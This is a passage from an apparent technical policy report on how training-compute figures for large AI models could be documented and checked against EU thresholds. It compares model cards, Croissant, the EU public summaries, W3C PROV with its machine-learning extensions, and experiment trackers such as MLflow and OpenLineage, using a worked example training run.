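6 · P · D = 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.0 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second run far exceeds the EU threshold and the first doesn't reach it, but their Croissant record is identical because it describes the data, not how each run used it. Adding the number of epochs would fix this only if the developer repeated all the data equally. A developer might train on 12 trillion tokens of web text once and 1 trillion tokens of computer code three times, which also makes 15 trillion tokens processed, from a dataset of 13 trillion. The record of the run therefore needs a token count for each source. A count of files or documents isn't enough, because the number of tokens depends on how a model's software splits the text.

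The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) dates the current version, 1.1, to January 2026. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that maintains the format, says this version adds provenance that software can act on, covering the full lineage of the data. For the example run, such a record could show that another model generated the synthetic text, which would alert a regulator to a stage that the developer had left out. The record would still describe only the text the developer kept, although compute for discarded samples also counts under the Commission's guidelines.

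### How often developers supply the figures

Hugging Face does not require model cards, and developers who write one may leave out any section. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had cards, and those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 2.0% had one on environmental impact. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, these shares were 81% and 9%.

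A model card's training section may contain very little useful information about compute. Only 39.5% of the training sections discussed settings such as the number of epochs, and 32.7% described the training data. Liang and colleagues found that Hugging Face's automatic training tools had apparently added 542 of the 639 environmental sections, so fewer than 100 of the 32,111 cards seem to have one that a person wrote.

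More recent figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered "compute requirements". In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) looked for actual numbers for 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each. They searched the cards, configuration files, and any technical reports and papers the cards linked to.

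| Published fact | Models | Share of 5,227 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 955 | 18.25% |
| Number of chips | 414 | 7.91% |
| Emissions from training | 292 | 5.58% |
| Training time | 179 | 3.42% |
| Electricity used | 15 | 0.29% |

The hardware-based estimate requires the training time, so an outsider could calculate it from published figures for at most 3.42% of these models. Evidently, many more cards mention compute than give a figure that can be used in the calculation.

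The structured emissions block has done no better than the prose. Hugging Face introduced it in 2022, and Wang and colleagues found it in 2,422 of about 2.1 million repositories. Irani, in *AI model cards in carbon.txt and an AI Sustainability Directory*, describes a directory that the Green Web Foundation built from the block in 2026. By then, about 2,500 of Hugging Face's 2.7 million models (0.09%) had the block. Around 650 of those did not follow the specified format, though Hugging Face still displayed their figures, and many others gave only the emissions. Irani suggests adding a field for training duration, which would supply the missing L.

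Some of the numbers are also impossible. Of 338 popular models with published emissions, Wang and colleagues rejected 46 after checking them by hand. One text moderation model had supposedly emitted 0.04 grams of CO₂, equivalent to running one GPU for about a second. If the developer meant kilograms, the figure would equal about 15 minutes of GPU use, which is conceivable for a small job. The published figure for Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B was 5,380 tonnes, about ten times the estimate for GPT-3, although Cosmos-Reason1-7B used about a hundredth of the training compute.

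These rates come from a site where most models are small and reporting is voluntary. A company that trains a model with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has lawyers and compliance staff, so its records should be better.

### The EU's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The template is a six-page word-processor file with sections on the developer and model, the sources of the data, and how the developer processed the data, for example to remove illegal content. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so it adds almost nothing to a compute estimate. But the requirement is a useful test of what happens when the law makes a mostly narrative document compulsory.

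*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for scoring these summaries, developed at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. It divides the template into 242 checks, with separate ones for the developer's name and contact address, for example. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important ones carry more weight. The results are used to calculate two grades from A+ to F. "Transparency" combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" combines accessibility and comprehension.

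One person scored each summary, and a second went over the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but two people scoring separately would have been a stronger test. The method also ignores questions that don't apply, so Bria AI, which trained only on licensed data and had little to disclose, did well. The evaluators worked from the published documents, so a clear and complete but false summary could have scored as well as an accurate one.

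By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries. The lab had graded 64 and was still evaluating the other 16.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+, D or F | 3 | 27 |

Small and open projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss Apertus models, got most of the top grades. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The lab also could not find summaries for 46 models that it thought needed one.

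The lab reports problems with accessibility, vagueness and missing information, and the five summaries scored in the original paper provide examples. Developers have no agreed place to publish summaries, so the researchers had to look through search engines, repositories and legal pages. Hugging Face put its summary on an interactive web page that was difficult to save. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, referred readers to outside papers for details of its public data. In its document for Phi-4, which it had not labelled as an official summary, Microsoft answered one question about data by stating that it follows the law. Even with a common template, the answers varied so much in form that comparing them took a lot of work. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions and a central portal with an online form.

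### Whether a required field would help

Templates take little time to fill in. When Liang and colleagues had a specialist write detailed cards for 42 popular models, each took about 40 minutes. Developers already know the format, and a journalist or civil servant can read the result without special software. A developer can also explain in prose why it left a stage out of its total, which a number alone can't show. Publication also helps preserve information, because other people keep copies. The 5,380-tonne figure for Cosmos-Reason1-7B has disappeared from its repository, but Wang and colleagues found it in a mirror and on Amazon's marketplace.

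The objection to hand-written statements is decisive for a compute figure, though. In a card for the example run, the developer might write that it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens for six weeks. That would be accurate and easy to understand, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether the model's training compute exceeded 10²⁵, or trace the token count or duration to a log. Mitchell and colleagues themselves wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading claims, and recommended outside audits as well.

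Making fields structured and compulsory would solve part of this. The public summaries suggest that a legal duty gets documents published. In March, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that only four developers had published a summary. Enforcement began in August, and by December there were 80 summaries. Some of the increase may come from new models and more searching, but the threat of fines probably explains much of it. Many of the summaries were still poor, as the number of C and D grades shows.

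A required field can also be filled in without saying anything useful about the model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to generate bills of materials, which are structured inventories, from 97,940 Hugging Face repositories. Every record had all the required fields, but these were items such as the format's name and a serial number, which software can supply without any information about the model. Descriptions were present in 99.99% of the records, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. Only 19 records had any information on energy consumption. Some of these gaps may exist because the software missed information that was in the repository.

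A required field mostly makes incompleteness visible. That is still useful because a program can take seconds to list every model that lacks a training time, whereas Wang and colleagues had to combine automated searches with manual checks. Software can also compare fields. In the example run, 10,322 MWh over 307,200 hardware days implies 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If someone typed 10 MWh by mistake, the implied power would be 1.4 watts, and the program could reject the entry. This check would not catch underreporting that is consistent across fields.

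The environmental sections that training tools wrote suggest a better way to prevent gaps, which is to have the training software fill in the fields. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation because it would let people skip the thinking, but fields such as chip count don't require any. The schema should also accept "not measured" with a reason, because developers who must enter a number will enter one even when they have no measurement.

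## W3C PROV and its machine-learning extensions

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV in April 2013 as a general standard for recording how people and software made something. PROV can represent a training run as a series of steps with dates, inputs and outputs, while model cards and Croissant records describe a finished model or dataset. To fill in records automatically, training software needs a format that describes steps as well as files.

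PROV is not specific to AI. *PROV*, a guide from the metadata standards organisation Dublin Core, lists genomics, journalism and government data among the fields the standard can serve. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes its purpose as exchange between different systems. Each system translates its records into a common model so that other programs can import and analyse them. In principle, a regulator could write one program that reads every developer's training records, whatever software produced them.

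### Entities, activities and agents

PROV has three basic types of thing and a set of relations between them. The following matter most for a training run.

| Term | Meaning | In the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file | Checkpoint A, the output of phase 1 |
| Activity | Something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities | Phase 1 |
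| Agent | A person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility | The training team |
| used | Links an activity to an entity that it began to use | Phase 1 and its training data |
| wasGeneratedBy | Links an entity to the activity that finished producing it | Checkpoint A and phase 1 |
| wasDerivedFrom | Links an entity to an earlier one that influenced it | The released model and checkpoint A |
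| wasAssociatedWith | Links an activity to an agent responsible for it | Phase 1 and the training team |

An activity can have a start time and an end time, and each use or generation can have its own time. All of these times are optional because the writer may not know them. A record can therefore follow the standard without containing any dates, and a regulator could not tell from such a record how long a phase lasted.

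PROV has no test for when one thing derives from another, so the person writing the record decides. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The act of painting used the paint and generated the picture, yet most people would not say that the picture derives from that paint. Similarly, a developer could reasonably record no derivation from discarded synthetic text to the model, although the Commission's guidelines count the compute that generated the text. A regulator adding up compute should therefore follow the "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" links, which lead from the synthetic text in the training data back to the activity that produced all the samples, including the discarded ones.

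PROV can also describe where a record itself came from. A bundle is a named set of statements that is itself an entity, so a developer can state that its logging software generated the bundle on the day phase 1 ended. If a lawyer instead compiled it months later in response to a request from the AI Office, the developer should record that. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, two people each write a bundle about the part of a process they observed, and a third party merges them. A developer and its cloud provider could do the same for phase 1. But a bundle's date and author are also just statements in the file, so anyone who can edit the file can change them unless someone has signed it.

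### The model and its encodings

PROV-DM, the data model, defines terms and their meanings but not a file format, so software needs an encoding of the model to store or send a record. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) lists twelve documents in the PROV family. Only four are Recommendations, W3C's full standards. The others are Notes, which W3C publishes without endorsing. Later encodings are member submissions, proposals from W3C's member organisations that also lack its endorsement.

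| Document | What it provides | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| PROV-DM | The data model | Recommendation |
| PROV-CONSTRAINTS | Rules for a consistent record | Recommendation |
| PROV-N | A notation for people to read | Recommendation |
| PROV-O | A vocabulary for linked data on the web | Recommendation |
| PROV-XML | An encoding in XML | Note |
| PROV-JSON | An encoding in JSON, a simple text format common in web software | Member submission, 2013 |
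| PROV-JSONLD | A newer JSON encoding that also works as linked data | Member submission, 2024 |

PROV-JSON is not a W3C standard, mostly because of timing. W3C's *Team Comment on the “The PROV-JSON Serialization” Submission* (2013) explains that a JSON encoding was not in the working group's original charter and that the group was about to close, so the University of Southampton submitted one instead. *The PROV-JSON Serialization* (Huynh, Jewell and colleagues, 2013) includes a schema that ordinary software can use to check that a file has the right structure. Open Provenance's *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (2020) calls it surprising that PROV-JSON became popular without being standardised, and suggests that web application developers preferred JSON.

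When W3C published the PROV-JSONLD proposal by Moreau and Huynh (2024), it stated that none of its groups was maintaining PROV, although it considered the specifications still relevant and influential (W3C, 2024). This helps archives, because a format that doesn't change stays readable. But a regulator that wanted new terms for compute, or a ruling on an unclear definition, would have no W3C group to ask. It would have to choose an encoding, fix the version and write the additions itself.

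### Phase 1 as a PROV record

In PROV-N, a record of phase 1 of the example run could look like this. The dates are invented.

```
entity(dev:data-1)
entity(dev:config-1, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
entity(dev:checkpoint-A)
agent(dev:training-team)
agent(dev:company, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])

activity(dev:phase-1, 2026-03-02T00:00:00, 2026-03-27T00:00:00)

used(dev:phase-1, dev:data-1, 2026-03-02T00:00:00)
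wasGeneratedBy(dev:checkpoint-A, dev:phase-1, 2026-03-27T00:00:00)
wasDerivedFrom(dev:checkpoint-A, dev:data-1)
wasAssociatedWith(dev:phase-1, dev:training-team, dev:config-1)
actedOnBehalfOf(dev:training-team, dev:company, dev:phase-1)
```

The prefix "dev" marks names that the developer chose, and a complete file would declare what the prefix stands for. A plan is a set of steps that an agent intends to follow, and in this example it is the configuration file for phase 1. The last line records that the team acted on behalf of the company, which keeps some of the responsibility.

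A program can read from this what went into phase 1, what came out, who was responsible and when it happened. The two times are 25 days apart, so L in the hardware formula is 2.16 million seconds, including any stoppages. To exclude stoppages, the developer could record each uninterrupted stretch as a separate activity, which would also show the regulator any steps that ran twice after a crash.

PROV has no terms for the other quantities, namely the number of chips, their peak speed, utilisation, FLOP, parameters and tokens. Developers can still record them by adding their own attributes. Suppose two companies, X and Y, each carry out a phase identical to phase 1 and describe it as follows, where "%% xsd:double" tells software to read a value as a decimal number.

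```
activity(x:phase-1, 2026-03-02T00:00:00, 2026-03-27T00:00:00,
  [ x:chips=8192,
    x:peakSpeed="1.0E15" %% xsd:double,
    x:utilisation="0.40" %% xsd:double ])

activity(y:phase-1, 2026-03-02T00:00:00, 2026-03-27T00:00:00,
  [ y:nodes=1024,
    y:peakSpeed="2.0E15" %% xsd:double,
    y:utilisation="0.95" %% xsd:double ])
```

Both records are valid PROV. Company X reports the number of chips, the peak speed for 16-bit numbers and the share of that speed achieved in training. Company Y reports the number of servers, each with eight chips, the peak speed for 8-bit numbers and the share of time the chips were busy. A program that multiplied each company's figures together and by the duration would get 7.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP for X, which is correct, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Y. If it accounted for the eight chips per server but not the other two differences, it would get 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Y.

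Moreau and Missier state that the PROV specification gives no interpretation to attributes from outside its own namespace, the set of names that W3C has defined. The prefixes let software distinguish "x:utilisation" from "y:utilisation", but they don't explain how the two terms differ. PROV makes two developers' records of inputs and outputs comparable, but it doesn't resolve disputes about what a compute field means.

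A regulator could fix this without changing the standard. Moreau and Missier encourage specialised versions of PROV for particular fields, provided they keep the meanings it already defines. The AI Office could publish a namespace of about a dozen terms, each with a unit and a definition, and require developers to attach them to every training activity. The main work would be agreeing on the definitions, which any other format would also require.

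### What a validity check would catch

W3C also published rules for checking whether a record is consistent. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) calls a record valid if it describes a possible history. For example, an entity must exist before anything can use it. Software can apply the rules automatically, though the standard recommends this but does not require it.

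A program that checks PROV records may not catch an error as obvious as a checkpoint being used before it was created. For example, a record might show that phase 1 finished checkpoint A on 27 March but phase 2 used it from 20 March. PROV's validity rules concern the order of events and disregard clock times, because records from different systems may come from clocks that disagree. Cheney and colleagues allow software to flag such dates as suspicious, but the record is still valid. A record in which a phase ends before it starts is valid for the same reason, even though a program would calculate negative compute from it. A regulator should add its own test of the dates, since one developer's logs ought to share a timeline.

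Software is certain to catch a loop in a provenance record, such as checkpoint B deriving from checkpoint A and A deriving from B, which would require each to be older than the other. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides explain how a program does this in *An Online Validator for Provenance*. The program first adds events that the record implies but doesn't mention, such as the creation of each entity. It then combines statements about the same thing and makes a table of which events must come before which others. If one event comes before a second and the second before a third, it adds that the first comes before the third, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The record is invalid if any event must come strictly before itself. A loop is more likely to come from a mistyped name than from fraud, but it would stop a regulator from tracing the model's lineage.

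The check on duplicate statements could matter more for compute. Each activity can have only one start time and one end time. If the developer states that phase 1 ended on 27 March and the cloud provider states that it ended on 26 March, the two statements cannot be combined and the check fails. The one-day difference is enough to bring the example run's hardware total below the EU threshold. The check works only if both parties use the same name for phase 1 and the regulator puts their statements in one set, because the rules treat each bundle separately.

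PROV validation would not catch conflicting chip counts. Under Cheney and colleagues' rules, software that combines two statements about one activity keeps the added attributes from both. If the developer entered 4,096 chips and the provider 8,192, the combined record would contain both numbers and still be valid. Moreau and colleagues note that a validator can ignore all added attributes except those that state a thing's type. A developer could halve the chip count for phase 1, lowering its hardware total to 6.5 × 10²⁴, and the record would still pass PROV validation.

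Validation also misses omissions. If the record includes the synthetic text but not the activity that generated it, the validator treats the text as the output of an unknown activity and reports no error. However, the regulator can run a separate query to find every entity with no recorded origin. For the example run, the query would return the web text, which the developer collected from outside, and the synthetic text, which the developer must have generated. Because PROV gives inputs and outputs a standard form, the same query would work on every developer's records.

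### Extensions for machine learning

Several research groups have added machine-learning terms to PROV and built software that uses them to record provenance during training. The groups mainly wanted to help scientists understand and repeat experiments, but their software also records some of what a regulator would need.

Souza, Azevedo and colleagues created PROV-ML at IBM Research with partners in Brazil and France, and described it in *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019). It combines PROV with ML Schema, a vocabulary for describing machine-learning experiments. Its terms separate training, validation and testing, and cover datasets, settings, the resulting model and its test scores. It also separates what the developer planned from what happened. It can record the number of examples in a dataset and, unlike Croissant, the number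 of passes through the data (epochs) in a training stage. It has no terms specifically for chips, peak speed or FLOP.

ProvLake collects these records. A programmer adds a short command at the beginning and end of each block of training code, for instance around every epoch and every batch (the group of examples that the model processes in one step). ProvLake then stores the inputs, outputs and times, along with the names of the computers and the job numbers from the cluster's scheduling software. A regulator could look up the job numbers in the scheduler's logs or a cloud provider's bills to find out how many chips each job had.

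Souza and colleagues tested it on models that identify geological structures in seismic images for the oil and gas industry. One training run took 21.3 minutes and produced about 15,000 events. With the best settings, recording them added 8.6 seconds, or 0.67%. Sending events to the database in groups of 50 helped, since smaller groups made a run about 7% slower. The largest test ran eight separate training jobs side by side on 48 GPUs, six per job, which hardly changed how long each job took. This test did not cover recording one large job spread across many machines.

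The follow-up paper, *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2021), reports overhead below 1% on a cluster with 393 nodes and 946 GPUs. Those figures describe the whole cluster, so they don't mean the test was larger than the 2019 tests, which used at most 48 GPUs on a cluster of the same size.

DLProv focuses on the links between steps. In *DLProv*, Pina (2025) compares it with MLflow, a popular experiment-logging tool. MLflow stores settings, results and files, but Pina argues that it treats them as properties of separate steps, so a data scientist has to work out which version of the prepared data went into which model. DLProv records those relations and exports them as a PROV file that can accompany the finished model. It works with several training frameworks, and users can query the records during training. In tests that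 included two standard sets of small images and a handwriting task, it added at most 1.4% to the running time. Pina also measured it against MLflow and took the result as further support for using DLProv in practice.

yProv4ML, from the University of Trento and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, is the system that records the most about hardware. *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes functions that log the number of parameters, memory use, GPU usage, the power drawn by processors and GPUs, and carbon emissions. The output is a PROV-JSON file. In a job that runs on many GPUs, each process can write its own file, and another PROV record lists all the files. Training software usually runs one process for each chip, so a regulator could estimate the number of chips by counting the files.

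Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, used it on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to study how large to make a planned model for satellite images of the atmosphere. They trained two designs in sizes from 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 GPUs, using about 800,000 image patches from 23 years of NASA data. The records let them compare each run's accuracy with its energy consumption. Runs were limited to two hours, and some didn't finish.

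These detailed logs can become large because JSON stores every number as text. One JSON record was 39.82 MB. When Padovani and colleagues moved the measurements into formats designed for arrays of numbers, the size fell to 2.74 MB in Zarr and 2.35 MB in NetCDF. Ordinary compression would have achieved much of that reduction, shrinking the JSON file to 8.65 MB. After the move, a small PROV file describes the run and points to the measurements, so a regulator would need both. yProv4ML can package everything in an RO-Crate, a format that bundles research files with a description of them.

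The next table shows how much of the two compute formulas each format covers.

| Quantity | PROV alone | PROV-ML with ProvLake | yProv4ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | No term | Indirectly, from computer names and job numbers | Indirectly, from the number of files |
| Time in use | Optional start and end | Start and end of each block of code | Running time and other logged times |
| Peak speed | No term | No term | No dedicated function |
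| Utilisation | No term | No term | "GPU usage" and power |
| Parameters | No term | If the user logs them as a setting | Yes |
| Data processed | No term | Number of examples and epochs | If the user logs it |

Entering "GPU usage" from the utilisation row as the utilisation in the hardware formula would repeat Company Y's mistake. The power readings are more useful because they come from the machines during training. They could support a separate energy-based estimate, which the EU's form makes difficult.

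### Distance from the largest training runs

These tests used far less compute than training the models that compute thresholds target. A full two-hour run on 128 GPUs used 256 GPU-hours. The example run takes 307,200 hardware days, or about 7.4 million chip-hours, which is nearly 29,000 times as many. Padovani and colleagues also mention using yProv4ML on more than 500 GPUs in parallel, but that is about 6% of the number of chips in phase 1.

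The overhead would not necessarily grow in proportion. If the example run processes 16 million tokens per step, it takes about 940,000 steps. One process recording the beginning and end of each step would create an event every two seconds on average. ProvLake handled about 12 events per second in its test, with an overhead of 0.67%. But if the processes for all 8,192 chips in phase 1 recorded every step, they would create about 4,000 events per second, far more than in any of these tests.

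A compute record needs much less detail. If hardware failures divided a run into 4,000 stretches, a file with the start, end, chip count and utilisation of each would be about a megabyte. The research systems produce so much data because scientists want to see how accuracy changes with each batch, which a regulator doesn't need. So size and speed are probably not serious obstacles to recording compute in PROV, although nobody has shown this with a run on thousands of chips.

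Adoption is a bigger problem. Padovani and colleagues write that provenance remains underused in machine learning because it takes work to integrate, produces more data than people can easily examine, and has benefits that may be slow to appear. Dublin Core's examples of PROV users include scientific workflow software, government open data and life sciences projects, but no developer of large AI models, though one might use PROV internally without having announced it.

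A legal duty would change the incentives, but developers would probably resist replacing their logging tools. Converting their existing logs to PROV would be easier. MLflow2PROV already turns MLflow logs and code histories into PROV records, but Pina points out that these records are incomplete because MLflow captures only part of what happened.

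## Experiment trackers and lineage stores: MLflow, ML Metadata and OpenLineage

Engineers keep logs of training for their own use, and a regulator could ask for those logs instead of a new document. An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each training attempt, so that a team can compare attempts and repeat the best one. MLflow is a popular tracker. A lineage store records which files each step read and wrote, so that a team can, for example, find every model trained on a faulty dataset. ML Metadata, part of Google's TensorFlow project, and OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, both record lineage.

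These tools record work as it happens, for people who have no interest in compute thresholds. By contrast, developers fill in the EU's Model Documentation Form afterwards, knowing what the AI Office will use it for. Engineers also have a practical reason to log chip counts accurately, because a false count would mislead colleagues who later try to fix a slow run. This advantage would shrink if regulators routinely asked for the logs, because developers would set up their tools with that in mind. The tools were also designed for purposes other than measuring compute, so the figures a regulator needs may be missing or have names that only the team understands.

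### What each tool records

MLflow's basic unit is the run, one execution of some code, such as phase 1 of the example run. For each run, MLflow records start and end times, parameters, metrics and output files such as checkpoints. Parameters are settings that stay the same during the run. Metrics are numbers that change during training, each with a timestamp and usually a step number. MLflow's *REST API* lets engineers choose the name of every parameter and metric, and it stores parameters as plain text. One team might record the number of chips as "gpus" and another as "world_size", while a third leaves it out because the cluster's scheduler already records it.

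An MLflow run can list its input datasets, with a hash for each. In MLflow 3, every checkpoint has its own ID, which can be used to find the run that produced it.

MLflow can also monitor hardware if the developer installs an extra library and turns the feature on. MLflow's *System Metrics* lists 12 default measurements, including GPU utilisation and power in watts, which the software takes every 10 seconds. None of them is a FLOP count or a peak speed. The software measures only the machine it runs on, so if phase 1 used eight-chip servers, one server's log would cover eight of the 8,192 chips. Logs from all the servers would contain about 1.8 billion utilisation readings alone. Microsoft's *Experiment tracking and observability* mentions a limit of 10 million metric steps, so a developer would probably log averages.

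TensorFlow's *ML Metadata* describes a structure much like PROV's. An artifact is an object such as a dataset or model, an execution is a step in the work, and an event records that a step used or produced an object. A context groups artifacts and executions, such as those in one project. The software can follow events backwards from a model to list everything upstream of it. A regulator could use this to find the stages of the example run, but would learn the chip count only if the developer had defined a property for it.

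ML Metadata can also check whether a step has already run on the same inputs, so that a pipeline can reuse the old output. Suppose the developer in the example had generated its synthetic text for an earlier project. The current project's context might then contain no generation step. A regulator who listed the executions in that context would miss the 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but could find that compute under the earlier project by tracing the text back through the events.

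OpenLineage sends a message whenever something important happens during a run. A job is a defined piece of work, such as training phase 1, and a run is one occurrence of it. OpenLineage's *The Run Cycle* defines six states for these messages: START, RUNNING, COMPLETE, ABORT, FAIL and OTHER. Each run must have one START message followed by one COMPLETE, ABORT or FAIL message, according to OpenLineage's reference for its Python software. Each message has a time and can name the run's input and output datasets. Any one message may be incomplete, so a reader has to combine all the messages with the same run ID.

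The standard's most useful feature for a regulator is the facet, a block of extra fields that a developer can attach to a job, run or dataset. The facets in OpenLineage's *Object Model* cover matters such as row counts and source code, but not chips or FLOP. However, anyone can define a new one. OpenLineage's *Facets & Extensibility* requires a custom facet to have a distinctive prefix and a link to a fixed version of its schema, and the project can later adopt it into the standard. The AI Office could publish a compute facet, and the final message from phase 1 might then look like this:

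```
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-03-27T00:00:00Z",
  "run": {
    "runId": "(unique ID)",
    "facets": {
      "aiOffice_compute": {
        "_schemaURL": "(address of the published definition)",
        "chips": 8192,
        "peakFlopPerSecond": 1.0e15,
        "modelFlopUtilisation": 0.40
      }
    }
  },
  "job": { "namespace": "dev", "name": "phase-1" },
  "inputs": [ { "namespace": "dev", "name": "data-1" } ],
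  "outputs": [ { "namespace": "dev", "name": "checkpoint-A" } ]
}
```

The start time is in the earlier START message. The schema would define each field, including which number format the peak speed refers to.

The three tools would represent phase 1 as follows.

| In the example run | MLflow | ML Metadata | OpenLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Run | Execution | Run of a job |
| Checkpoint A | Logged model | Artifact | Dataset |
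| Link between phase 1 and its data | Dataset logged as an input | Event | Input named in a message |
| Number of chips | Parameter with any name | Property, if the developer defines one | Custom facet |

### Assembling the example run

Suppose the AI Office receives an export of the developer's entire tracker, mostly small experiments unrelated to the released model. The office's analyst would start with the released model and use its hash or ID to find the run that produced it, phase 2. If the developer logged phase 2's inputs, the analyst can trace checkpoint A back to phase 1 and the datasets back to whatever produced them. The analyst then multiplies the number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation for each run found this way and adds the results.

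By default, an MLflow search returns at most 1,000 runs and omits deleted ones, so the analyst has to request deleted runs explicitly and fetch any further pages of results.

Restarts complicate the addition. Suppose phase 1 crashed after 10 days and the team restarted it from a checkpoint saved six hours before the crash. On Databricks' cloud platform, retrying a job creates a new MLflow run, so phase 1 would appear as one run of 10 days and another of 15. Microsoft's guide shows how to resume under the old run's ID instead, which would leave a single run. The analyst has to know which convention the team followed.

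If the training were logged as two runs, the first would probably have the status "FAILED", one of five statuses listed in Databricks' *The Run object*. A program that added up only finished runs would leave out 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and put the hardware total at 7.3 × 10²⁴ instead of 1.01 × 10²⁵. But the released model contains nearly all of the first run's 10 days of work, because the second run continued from the first run's checkpoint.

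Token counts can produce the opposite error. Suppose phase 1 accounted for 11 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens, and the token counter resumed from the checkpoint after the crash. The failed run's counter would end at 4.4 trillion and the second run's at 11 trillion. Adding the two final readings counts most of the failed run's tokens twice and raises the architecture-based estimate for the whole training from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.16 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. The analyst can avoid this by subtracting each run's starting reading from its final reading before adding the runs together.

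A single resumed run has a different problem, because the time between its start and end includes any cluster downtime. If repairs took two days, phase 1 would seem to have lasted 27 days, and its compute would come out at 7.6 × 10²⁴ instead of 7.1 × 10²⁴. The metrics would show the two-day gap. They would also show which steps ran twice, since MLflow keeps both readings for the same step number. However, a normal request for a run returns only the latest value of each metric, so the analyst has to request the full history.

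The six repeated hours used about 7 × 10²² FLOP. If the analyst excluded them because the crash destroyed that work, the hardware total would still be just above 10²⁵ FLOP, but excluding the same amount for a second such crash would bring it below that.

OpenLineage records restarts more clearly. Each attempt is a separate run with its own final message, and a "parent" field can link the attempts to the process that launched them. An optional "root" field can identify the operation that started the whole chain. However, a severe crash might prevent the software from sending a FAIL message, leaving the run with no recorded end. The analyst would then have to take the end time from the last RUNNING message or the cluster's scheduling logs.

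A change in the number of chips should also start a new run. When software sends a facet a second time for the same run, the new version replaces the old one entirely. If the developer treated phases 1 and 2 as one run and updated the compute facet in between, a reader would see 4,096 chips at 35% for all 45 days. That gives 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training instead of 9.56 × 10²⁴. The original messages may still exist, but a database that keeps only the current state would lose the earlier chip count.

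The analyst still has to find the synthetic data job. OpenLineage connects jobs through dataset names, which it derives from where the files are stored. Suppose the developer generated synthetic text in one storage area, and an engineer filtered it and copied the result to another without logging either step. The generation job's output and phase 1's input then have different names, so the trace from the model ends at the filtered text. The total leaves out the generation job and comes to 9.56 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The software reports no error because each record is valid by itself.

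A search for datasets with no recorded origin would find the filtered text. The analyst can also compare the tracker with the cluster's own accounting records. If the cloud provider billed 307,200 hardware days over the period and the runs upstream of the model account for 286,720, the developer has 20,480 left to explain. Some of the difference might come from unrelated experiments, but the question is specific enough to answer quickly. On Databricks, each submission also creates a job record that covers the compute used and the retries, and the submission's configuration file lists the number and type of chips. Those records would often be better evidence of N than anything in the MLflow run.

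### What "utilisation" means

An analyst who has found every run still needs U, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. The "GPU utilisation" in a tracker is instead the share of time the chips were busy. Splunk's *GPU Metrics*, the documentation for a monitoring product, defines a chip as busy whenever it is running a program, even one that uses only a small part of it.

Google Cloud provides a finer measure called SM activity. A GPU contains many processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and SM activity is the average share of time that each had work in progress. According to Google Cloud, Nvidia considers 80% or more to be effective use. But an SM can have work in progress while doing little arithmetic, so this measure also tracks time rather than the amount of computation.

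Engineers who want to know the share of peak speed use one of two other measures. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model requires, about 6 · P for each token. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation that the chips perform, including recomputed activations. With full recomputation, which raises the operations per token from 6 · P to 8 · P:

HFU = (8 · P · D) / (N · L · H) = 4/3 · MFU

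All four measures could describe phase 1 at once. The table uses invented readings for the first two and assumes full recomputation for HFU.

| Measure | Reading | Phase 1 compute if entered as U (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | 95% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| SM activity | 80% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| HFU | 53% | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| MFU | 40% | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |

Under either of the first two readings, phase 1 alone would exceed the EU threshold. An analyst should notice the mistake, because language model training normally achieves 20% to 60% of peak speed. A developer that entered the wrong measure would also overstate its own compute, and so would have strong reason to correct the figure.

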